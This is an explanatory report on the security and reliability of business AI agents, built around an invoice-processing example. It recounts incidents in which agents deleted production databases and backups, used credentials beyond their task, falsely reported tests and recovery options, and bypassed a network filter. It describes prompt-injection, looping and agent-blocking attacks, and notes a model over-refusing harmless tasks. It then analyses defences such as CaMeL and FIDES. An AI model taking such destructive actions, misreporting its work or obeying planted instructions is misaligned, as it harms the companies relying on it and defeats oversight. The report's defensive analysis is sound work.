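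Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system, and that the agent had been told not to proceed without human approval. Lemkin had repeated the ban on changes 11 times, according to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese overview of such accidents. But the ban was text in a prompt, like the spending limit in Howe's invoice demonstration. The agent still had direct access to the production database while developing the software, which SaaStr considers the biggest cause. When its queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the live data.

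The agent also produced false information before and after the deletion. According to NDTV, Lemkin complained that it had covered up faults with fake data, fake reports and false claims about unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program. After the deletion, it told him that a rollback to an earlier version would not work, but he tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded.

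A false statement like this can prolong an outage. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have spent weeks rebuilding a database he could have restored. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

The agent's widely reported admission that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of what happened, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The commands in the log are better evidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility and called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

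### One label for an attack and an accident

OWASP gives both cases as examples of supply-chain attacks, in which an adversary compromises a component that the agent depends on. Amazon Q fits this description. For Replit, the same guide attributes the incident to poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without isolation and unvalidated prompts, which are design faults that no adversary introduced.

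Although the two cases share a label, they required different responses. The Amazon Q case was an attempt at intent hijacking, since the attacker supplied the agent's task, while the Replit case combined a misread goal with hallucinations. Amazon had to revoke the stolen authority, remove the attacker's code and tell customers to delete every copy of version 1.84.0. Those steps would not have helped Replit, whose agent was running the software Replit intended to supply. A count of attacks based on OWASP's examples would therefore include an accident.

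### Deletions and outages in 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups with one request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

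The agent had been doing a routine task when it encountered a credential mismatch. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, it found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to run the deletion. The token had unrestricted permissions, and the deletion required no confirmation. In a message quoted by Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. If that is accurate, a single unchecked guess led directly to an irreversible action, with no later step at which anyone could have caught the mistake.

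Business Today's own summary instead says that the agent had been given access to Railway and misread an instruction to clean up unused resources. The difference affects who is responsible, because an agent that searches for a credential has gone further beyond its task than one that misuses the access it was given.

International Business Times UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Rental staff could not find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars. Annual availability barely reflects this harm, since a 30-hour outage still leaves a service available 99.7% of the year. Crane blames the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it makes those connections safe. Others replied that user error could not be ruled out, and most of the published detail comes from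 Crane himself.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a customer-facing system the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon disputes the cause of the outage.

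Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI". It said a misconfigured role had given too much access, which could happen with any tool or with a manual change. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. The service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage entirely false. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action.

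Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro deleted the environment. The two accounts are therefore compatible on the main point, because a person may have granted too much access and the agent may then have chosen a destructive way to use it. The outage would probably not have happened without both. Amazon sells Kiro and so has an interest in blaming the permission, but it also responded by requiring a second person to review access to production systems.

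A similar dispute followed the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a television competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites a Swedish newspaper's sources, who said that an agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

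One developer's account shows how little time people have to intervene. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) describes an assistant that completed ten repair tasks correctly and then had to rebuild a test copy of the developer's files. In the test copy, 614 folders were links to the working files. The agent followed these links while clearing the copy and deleted 48,218 working files, along with about 7,300 files it was meant to delete. The deletion took 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second, so a person who stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost thousands of files. The agent had the right goal and a reasonable plan, but it was wrong about what the folders contained.

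Nobody has reported an attacker in any of these cases of data loss, and the one known attack, on Amazon Q, failed. Cyera claims in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* to have found 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. But Cyera sells protection against such damage, and its count doesn't give a rate because the number of agents in use is unknown. The public cases still suggest that a company should expect to lose data to its own agent's mistakes as well as to sabotage.

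### Loops and needless work

OWASP's entry on resource overload, T4, covers attackers who use up an agent's computing power, memory or outside services. They might send inputs that need unusually heavy analysis, set many agents to work at once, trigger enough calls to use up a quota, or start tasks that fill the memory other services share. OWASP considers agents more exposed than chatbots because agents can start tasks and further processes on their own. Two of its entries on multi-agent systems also include floods of tasks that delay important work.

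The reflection loop trap, which OWASP lists under goal manipulation, draws an agent into endless self-analysis and needs much less traffic. An invoice with two contradictory totals and a note that both are final might make the invoice agent recheck its arithmetic repeatedly. A limit on incoming messages would not help, because one message is enough.

The first large experiment on such attacks used models that are now obsolete. *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 144 tasks that involved more than 300 tools, with a second language model simulating the tools' responses. Without an attack, agents running on GPT-3.5-Turbo failed 15.3% of the tasks. Adding an instruction to repeat the previous action many times raised the failure rate to 59.4%. Assuming that every task that failed without the attack also failed with it, the attack caused about 52% of the otherwise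 successful tasks to fail. GPT-4's failure rate rose from 9.1% to 32.1%, and Claude 2's from 10.5% to 88.1%.

In these tests, the attack text was part of the user's own request, but few users want to disable their own agent. The researchers therefore also built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for CSV files, and put the attack text outside the user's request.

| Location of the attack text | Gmail agent: loop | Gmail agent: wrong action | CSV agent: loop | CSV agent: wrong action |
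|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 90% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| An email or data file | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent's memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row is the relevant one for a company whose agent reads email from strangers. In that row, the attacker succeeded more often by asking for an irrelevant action than by asking for a loop. The zeros for the CSV agent suggest that the agent's task also matters, because an agent that uses a file for calculations is less likely to act on sentences in it.

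These agents failed visibly, but later attacks let the agent finish its task while making it do far more work than necessary. *Clawdrain* (2026), a paper on attacks through agents' skills, reviews attacks that make models reason at excessive length or keep them from ending their answers. It notes that researchers rarely measure resource use separately from whether the agent completed its task and answered correctly.

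*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) used an automated search to turn harmless tool servers into malicious ones that drew the agent into a long exchange before giving it the result. One method was to make the agent send long sequences of numbers, supposedly for calibration. The agent still got the right answer, so a company that checked only answers would have missed the attack. The cost of a query rose by a factor of up to 658, and the exchanges ran to over 60,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge for text.

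The 658-fold increase in tokens is less alarming than it looks. If both maximums came from the same query, the ordinary version used only about 90 tokens, and the multiple would be much smaller for an agent that normally uses thousands. The experiment also used a simulator with fixed tool responses and tasks that needed one tool, so it cannot show what would happen in a long business process.

A tool can cause needless work without giving the agent any false information. *OverServe* (2026) describes a status tool for a directory of records. The tool's description truthfully explains that updates continue in the background, whether or not anyone calls the tool. In each of two runs, the agent made 42 tool calls, 8.4 times the normal number, and 38 of them were status checks. Two runs are too few to establish how common this is, but filters for malicious instructions would miss it because the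 tool contained no instructions or false claims.

### What a loop costs

More calls usually raise the cost faster than their number suggests, because the software sends the growing history back to the model at every step. If the first prompt contains *b* tokens and each step adds *m* more, the total input over *n* calls is

input tokens = *nb* + *mn*(*n* − 1) / 2

Suppose, for illustration, that the invoice agent's input starts at 4,000 tokens, grows by 500 at each step and costs $3 per million tokens. The example ignores output and the discounts many providers give for repeated text. If an invoice normally takes five calls, a tool like the one in *OverServe* would raise that to 42.

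| | Normal invoice | Invoice with repeated status checks |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 5 | 42 |
| Input tokens | 25,000 | 598,500 |
| Cost per invoice | $0.075 | $1.80 |
| Cost per day for 100 invoices | $7.50 | $180 |

Calls increase 8.4-fold, but the cost increases 24-fold. Even so, $180 a day would not ruin a company that pays single bills of $18,400.

The larger danger is that the agent reaches its spending limit, which can turn a small overspend into an outage. If the company allows it $500 a month, about three times its normal cost, the repeated checks use that up on the third day. Either the agent stops or somebody has to authorise more money without yet knowing why it needs it.

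Time can run out even sooner. If a malicious tool makes the model write 60,000 extra tokens for each invoice, at 60 tokens a second, each invoice takes almost 17 minutes longer. This adds about 28 hours to a hundred invoices handled one after another. The backlog grows every day, even though each invoice is processed correctly. Running several copies of the agent would clear the queue but use up any shared quota faster.

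### Agents that block each other

Two agents can block each other even when both follow their rules. Suppose the invoice company bars its invoice agent from completing a change to a supplier's bank details until all pending payments to that supplier have cleared, and bars its payment agent from paying a supplier whose record has a pending change. Each rule is sensible, but a supplier with both a pending payment and a pending change will never be paid. Programmers call this a deadlock. Neither agent reports an error, because each is waiting as instructed.

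An attacker could exploit the same rules by requesting a change to a supplier's bank details, which would freeze that supplier's payments even if the company never approved the change. OWASP's entry on communication poisoning describes a related attack, in which an attacker creates artificial disagreements between agents until they can no longer solve problems together. If a payment needs every agent's consent, one agent that always objects can block it.

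*CORBA* (2025) introduced an attack in which blocking spreads. It defines an agent as blocked if, from some time *t*₀ onwards, it gives the same useless response *R* whenever it receives the attacker's prompt *P*:

response(agent, *P*, *t*) = *R* for every *t* ≥ *t*₀

The attack continues because the blocked agent passes the instruction back to itself, which renews the block, and on to the agents it communicates with. According to *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, the attack works however the agents are connected.

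Xie and colleagues' model of how false claims spread explains why the layout would matter so little. In that model, an error grows if agents pass it on faster than they abandon it. A blocked agent never abandons the instruction, so in the model the block eventually reaches every agent that messages can reach, provided each attempt has some chance of success. The layout affects only how long this takes. A real system might do better, because ordinary code can easily detect and restart an agent that repeats one response. The restart must also clear the instruction from the agent's messages and memory, or the block will return.

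Agents can also halt a workflow simply by depending on one another. If a process needs *n* agents, each available with probability *a*, and their outages are unrelated, then

availability of the process = *a*^*n*

If a process needs five agents, each available 99% of the time and failing independently, it is available 95.1% of the time. That is about 35 hours of downtime in a 30-day month, compared with about 7 for a single agent. If all five use the same model provider and fail only when it fails, downtime is only about 7 hours, but all the agents stop at once, so none can take over from another.

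### Recovery time and lost work

Companies measure recovery from an outage in two ways. The recovery time is how long work takes to resume. The recovery point is the latest moment covered by the restored data, and everything entered after it is lost. A company that restores a month-old copy within minutes has a short recovery time but loses a month of data.

The recovery point depends on how often the system makes copies. Replit's *Data recovery* describes two options: restoring a production database to a chosen moment, with seven days of history on one plan, and restoring it from a full daily snapshot. With daily snapshots, a deletion can destroy up to 24 hours of work, or 12 on average if it is equally likely at any time. The invoice company would lose up to 100 invoices.

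A company could easily miss one exception. Replit explains that its provider archives a database after 24 hours without use and skips snapshots until someone uses the database again. Snapshots then resume at the next scheduled time, so the first work after a quiet period can go almost a day without a copy.

Recent deletions show that where a backup is stored matters as much as how old it is. Two further cases involved Claude. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how a request to update page numbers led to the loss of a year of lecture notes.

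| What the agent reportedly deleted | Surviving copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SaaStr's database on Replit | Earlier versions on the platform | Recovered, although the agent had called this impossible |
| PocketOS's database | None on the deleted volume; an older partial backup | Three months of reservations missing at first |
| Production database in Antipov's report | Backups | Partly recovered |
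| 48,218 working files | Project history on the same computer, also damaged | File names survived, but not all the contents |
| Swedish television season | None of the edit; the raw footage survived | Editors had to start again |
| Law professor's notes | Dropbox, a separate online service | Recovered |

The request that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted its backups, because they were stored on the same volume. The developer with the 48,218 files had a Git repository, which records every saved version of a project, but the agent's deletion damaged that too. A copy protects against an agent only if the agent does not have permission to change or delete it. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS got its data back two days later, a better outcome than the table suggests.

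A false record creates a different problem for recovery. People usually notice a missing database at once, while recent copies are still good, but every copy made before someone finds a false account number contains it. A clean copy still exists only if

time until discovery < time for which the company keeps copies

In the earlier example, the supplier calls 20 days after the first missed payment. If the company keeps seven days of history, every copy contains the attacker's account number. If it keeps 30 days, it has a clean copy, but restoring that copy would also erase legitimate changes. The company will therefore probably have to stop payments while it corrects its current records one by one, so the loss of integrity would also cause a loss of availability.

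False data can also hide a deletion. If an agent fills a gap with invented records, as Lemkin said Replit's agent had done to hide faults, the database looks complete. Staff may then discover the loss only after the last good copy has expired.

### When the company switches the agent off

The length of a shutdown depends largely on how much the company has to check, and a reliable log of the agent's changes can reduce that work. Suppose the invoice company has 400 suppliers and finds one false account number. If it cannot tell which other records the agent changed, it has to confirm all of them by phone. At ten minutes a call, this takes 67 hours, or more than eight working days for one employee. If a log shows that the agent changed only 30 records since the last known good date, the calls take five hours.

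An attacker may therefore be able to stop work without corrupting much data. One proven false entry, or a credible claim of one, could make a careful company suspend payments. The company would be right to do so, because each further payment might go to a thief, but its honest suppliers would have to wait.

OpenAI used this kind of containment on a larger scale in September 2026, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A model without tools can still write text, but it cannot search a database or update a record, so any agent that depends on it stops working. The Associated Press described the measure as a pause in training, which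 suggests that it affected OpenAI's own researchers more than its customers.

Leaving the agents running had already caused problems for outsiders. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security controls, impaired their services or otherwise affected their websites. Some agents had used public wiki pages as message boards, and people had to clean up the pages afterwards.

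The harm from a shutdown also depends on whether anyone can still do the work by hand. If an employee needs ten minutes to process an invoice, 100 invoices take nearly 17 hours, or a day's work for just over two people. A company that kept those people can switch off its agent and keep paying suppliers, but one that reassigned them when it introduced the agent may feel pressure to turn the agent back on before finding the fault.

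## Defences, and which property each one protects

A company usually switches off its agent only when other defences have failed. Those defences act when the agent reads a document, when it chooses its steps, just before it acts, and while an error is still spreading. Each one reduces the number of tasks completed, costs money or adds delay, and few protect confidentiality, integrity and availability equally.

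### Training, detectors and faithful reading

Developers train models to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over text in a document. Other defences work without changing the model. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. A detector, often another model, scans for hostile instructions and blocks the document or removes the suspicious part.

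*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent failures and defences, concludes that such measures partly reduce the risk but do not solve the problem in general. In 2025, researchers tailored attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them over 90% of the time, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

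The same paper quotes OpenAI's view that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Ordinary language, unlike a database query language, has no fixed grammar that would let software separate instructions from data. A company therefore has to plan for some attacks getting past the model.

Detectors also stop legitimate work. Suppose the invoice company receives 2,000 invoices a month, two of them hostile, and its detector catches 90% of hostile invoices but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 20 false alarms a month and at most two real ones. Employees may then start releasing flagged invoices without reading them.

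Models can be overcautious even without a detector. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless office, banking, messaging and travel tasks that contained no attack. They suspect that the model associated the test environment with prompt injection, so it may refuse far less often in a real office.

Some attacks work because software extracts different text from what a human reader sees. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an invoice that displays $1,000 but is read by a simple text extractor as 1,000,000. In another document, the extractor reverses which party to a contract must compensate the other. The paper's tool, PRISM, passes the model the text a person would see. This would remove the white paragraph from the forged invoice but would not help with a false account number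 printed in black.

### How CaMeL would process an invoice

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is designed to limit what can happen if a model obeys hostile text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan. The system would process the $18,400 invoice as follows.

1. The company's request to process the day's invoices goes to the privileged model. This model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short program to fetch each invoice, extract the supplier number, order number and amount, find the order, compare the values and mark the invoice as matched if they agree.

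2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.

3. The quarantined model reads the email and extracts the three values. It has no tools, so it cannot update a supplier record even if it obeys the white paragraph.

4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. Anything calculated from a tagged value inherits its restrictions.

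5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the company's policy. For example, the policy might allow a change of bank details only if the new account number came from a trusted source.

The white paragraph contains an instruction to add a step, but the privileged model finished writing the program before any model read the email. The program has no step that changes bank details, so the attack fails.

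The policy check matters when the company's procedure includes such a step. If the program updates the account number whenever it differs from the one on file, a forged invoice can trigger the update without adding anything to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The policy would block the update because the number came from an email. It would also block a genuine change of bank, so an employee would have to handle both.

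CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues take these figures from CaMeL's developers, who used OpenAI's o3 model. CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

The loss in completed tasks can be much larger with a weaker model. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 97 tasks without any attacks, and it completed 49. Of the other 48, 22 failed because the model's plan did not do what the user wanted, and most of the rest failed because the security policies blocked a harmless task.

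### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator directed one agent that searched a database and another that sent messages. All three used CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

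The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned an extra email. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

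The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. Only the message reaches the receiving agent's privileged model, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. At the invoice company, the fixed instruction "pay the matched invoice" could go in the message, but the supplier's name and the amount would have to go in the variables.

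Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models, each on 949 attack cases adapted from AgentDojo, and measured the cost on a separate set of multi-agent professional tasks.

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Average loss of completed tasks, all five models | – | 21.6 points | 24.8 points |
| Average loss, two strongest models | – | 13.4 points | About 14.3 points |

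Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5, the experiment therefore found a drawback to CaMeL but no benefit. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers warn that stronger ones might succeed. The case for using CaMeL with the best models rests mainly on its design, which prevents planted text from adding steps, however persuasive the text is.

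### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES also hides untrusted data from the planning model. Unlike CaMeL, it lets that model read the data when a task requires it, but the agent then loses permission to take certain actions.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain that FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label in each case:

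integrity(*x* with *y*) = trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted

readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If accounts and purchasing may read a price list, and accounts and legal may read a contract, only accounts may read a summary of both. FIDES uses the labels to enforce two main policies. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if it chose the action without reading untrusted data. The agent may send data out only if every recipient has permission to read it. A company can relax this second rule for messages the agent decided to send before reading anything untrusted.

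An agent often needs a little information from an untrusted email to choose its next step. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the email contains an invoice, or choose from a fixed list. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but a single "yes" cannot contain new instructions.

In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, but 21 did with them off. Adding the policies to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, so the main benefit of hiding data is that the agent can complete more tasks under the same policies. These are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack:

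| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

In banking, the setting closest to invoice processing, FIDES still left almost half the tasks undone. The loss was smaller with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

Microsoft researchers Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) later argued in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons put label-based defences at an unfair disadvantage, because the benchmark lets an undefended agent act freely, whereas companies rarely let one take consequential actions without human approval. They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and has access to the policies when it plans, so it can avoid steps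 that would require permission. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a document instead of approving each action based on it, so an email that lists ten tasks needs one endorsement instead of ten approvals. This saves time but makes a mistake more serious, because an employee who endorses an invoice with a hidden paragraph also marks that paragraph as trusted. The person should see exactly the text the agent will read.

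CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues developed, extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. It can require a confirmation before a change, or require that a step eventually happens. For the invoice company, a useful rule would be:

always(invoice matched ⇒ eventually(payment made or invoice sent to an employee))

CaMeLoT protects availability, which most of these designs neglect, by rejecting a plan that would leave an invoice waiting forever. In a test with seven unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL could not express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds rather than how often agents produce such plans. CaMeLoT cannot guarantee that a tool will work when the plan runs.

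All these guarantees depend on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed version of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted. CaMeL's developers showed two ways to leak information past their own system, one of them through an error the attacker triggers. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) says that designers often relax such guarantees to keep a system usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely.

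Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, found a related weakness in the benchmarks. Agents can complete many of the tasks without letting outside text influence their plans, which favours defences that ignore such text. The researchers tested eight defences on tasks where the agent had to use what it found, and none combined high security, high task completion and speed. Some defences that controlled actions cost up to three times as much to run, while others refused tasks early.

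### A false figure in the right field

An agent that uses CaMeL or FIDES can still act on a forged invoice. The quarantined model extracts the false amount, and the interpreter correctly records that it came from a supplier's email. The attacker has not added or changed any of the program's steps. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also manipulate the quarantined model, for example by making it return an empty summary.

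If a company required every value used in a payment to come from a trusted source, its agent couldn't process any invoices, because invoices come from outside. Labelling an amount as untrusted gives the company a reason to check it but doesn't show whether it is correct.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested how models handle false statements in the source material they use to write compliance documents. For most models, attacks that falsified a fact succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and even the most robust model, Claude Sonnet, accepted almost half of them. The paper suggests that a correction looks like a normal request, while an order to ignore earlier instructions looks suspicious. It recommends comparing several sources to catch false facts before they reach other systems.

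*ClawSafety* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Researchers tried twelve versions of a web page with false figures, including some with cover stories about account migrations, and the agent rejected all of them because it preferred its local files. The results probably differ because this agent had an independent record to compare with the page.

The invoice agent also has independent records in its purchase orders and the account numbers already on file. However, models do not always favour local files, and *ClawSafety* found that attacks could succeed by changing how the agent interpreted correct data. Ordinary code should therefore compare the amount and supplier number with the purchase order, regardless of how the model explains a difference.

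### Fewer permissions, and confirmation from outside

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, so that even if it forms a harmful plan, it cannot carry out steps that need other permissions. In Costa and colleagues' experiment, a filter that removed tools the task did not need reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20. A model chose which tools to remove, so the filter offered no guarantee. An attacker could also still use some of the tools the task needed.

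OWASP's principle of least agency also applies to autonomy, so an agent should not make its own decisions where a fixed procedure would do. The invoice agent needs a model to read an unfamiliar invoice, but not to decide whether to compare the invoice with the order. It could also propose changes to bank details instead of making them.

OWASP suggests granting an agent access to a tool only when needed and withdrawing that access immediately afterwards. The invoice agent could then edit a supplier's bank details only while the company had a confirmed request open for that supplier. An attacker would have to act during that period, and any planted account number would have to match the confirmed one.

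Progent enforces least privilege by checking each tool call against a set of rules. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers reported that it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues also tested it with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack tailored to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They think the tailored attack may have been weak because disguising the instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it.

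With this protection, the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task required about 15 times as many model calls. The test was small and not peer-reviewed, and Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools based on similar principles. Progent also does not track where a value came from, so a rule that permits changes to bank details could allow a change to an attacker's account number.

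Another check compares the agent's plan with the user's request. OWASP recommends such checks to detect changes in an agent's goal, and CaMeLoT can turn a request into rules about which actions a plan must or must not include. The check works well for a narrow request, such as summarising an email, because a payment would clearly be out of place. It works less well when an employee asks the invoice agent to process the day's mail, because updating a supplier record could be part of that job.

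A change to a supplier's bank details needs confirmation through a second channel. An employee calls the supplier on a number that the company recorded before the request arrived, and the software holds the change until the employee enters the result. The agent must not supply the number or report that the check is complete. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a false entry in an assistant's memory corrupts the policy checks on a payment. The assistant tells a finance employee that the payment has passed, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment.

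Confirmation takes little time if the company limits it to important changes. If 20 of the company's 400 suppliers change banks in a year and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take 3 hours 20 minutes a year. Approving 100 payments a day, at two minutes each, would take an employee that long every day. However, the calls would not catch the misread supplier number, because the agent never changed Northgate's bank details.

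### When a second checker helps

Two checkers are much better than one only if they miss different errors. Suppose each misses a share *m* of errors, and *ρ* measures how strongly their misses coincide, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if both always miss the same ones. Then:

P(both miss) = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors (*m* = 10%) and their misses are uncorrelated, together they miss 1%. If the correlation *ρ* is 0.5, they miss 5.5%, and if it is 1, they miss 10%, so the second checker adds nothing.

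OWASP recommends that several agents validate important decisions, but the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, may be high if they use the same model and read the same scan. Code that compares the supplier number with the purchase order is likely to make different mistakes from a model that reads the invoice. A phone call provides evidence that neither the code nor the model has.

A second checker can also delay more legitimate work. If each checker wrongly stops 2% of good invoices and their mistakes are unrelated, the two together stop almost 4%. Checkers that fail in different ways catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

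### Containing an error that gets through

If a false fact passes every check, the company can still limit how far it spreads. Source labels help by linking each fact to its evidence, a link that was missing from the invoice agent's note about Northgate Bearings.

OWASP recommends recording the source of each memory update and checking new information before the agent keeps it for later sessions. For the invoice agent, the simplest rule would be to save a supplier number only after code has matched it to a purchase order. A general fact-checker would not help, because the company's supplier numbers are private. OWASP also recommends keeping earlier versions of the memory so that the company can restore a valid one. OWASP does not report how well its recommendations work.

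Spending limits cap losses. If the company had allowed only one payment to a new account until the supplier confirmed receipt, the attacker in the bank-details example would have received $18,400 instead of $55,200. The limit would not have prevented the false record that led to the payments.

Limiting how many agents may use an unconfirmed fact can slow its spread. In the simple model of errors passing between agents, if each misled agent passes a false claim to three others, and each of those has a 40% chance of accepting it, the claim tends to keep spreading. If each agent may pass it to only two others, the claim misleads an average of five agents before it dies out. Sotiropoulos recommends similar limits, including dividing agents into separate groups and restricting how quickly they can act.

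A circuit breaker stops work when a measurement crosses a threshold. OWASP advises suspending agents that use too many resources and watching for repeated calls to the same tool. An invoice normally takes five calls, so the company might stop the agent at 15. Under the earlier cost assumptions, this limit would reduce the cost of an invoice caught in a 42-call loop from $1.80 to about $0.34, and the invoice would then go to an employee.

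Because a false record may cause no failures, the company should also watch business measurements, such as the number of supplier bank accounts changed in a day. This would catch an attack on many suppliers but would miss a single careful change.

Staged commits keep the agent's changes separate from the live records until checks are complete. The invoice agent could write its changes to a temporary copy during the day, and code could check them together at four o'clock. The payment agent would see only the approved records. The delay gives the invoice agent time to correct its mistakes before anyone acts on them, but it does not help with errors that nobody notices.

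If an error reaches the live records, a rollback restores an earlier version. To avoid erasing legitimate work, the company needs a log of what each change depended on, so that it can undo the false account number and find the payments that used it. A rollback cannot reverse a bank transfer, so payments should come last in a staged process, after the company has checked everything it can still undo.

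### Human approval under load

Human approval can stop an action that every automated check has allowed, but people pay less attention as requests accumulate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) summarises research showing that how well approval works varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. If employees approve every request automatically, the agent is more independent than the company's policy describes.

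The paper suggests measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen shows them the consequences. It also recommends mixing deliberately wrong proposals into the queue and blocking them from taking effect. A company needs many such tests to estimate a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 wrong proposals, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 68% to 99%.

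OWASP advises companies to automate low-risk approvals, share the work among reviewers and show them the riskiest cases first. It also suggests watching for requests that one reviewer denies and another later approves, since an attacker may keep asking until somebody agrees.

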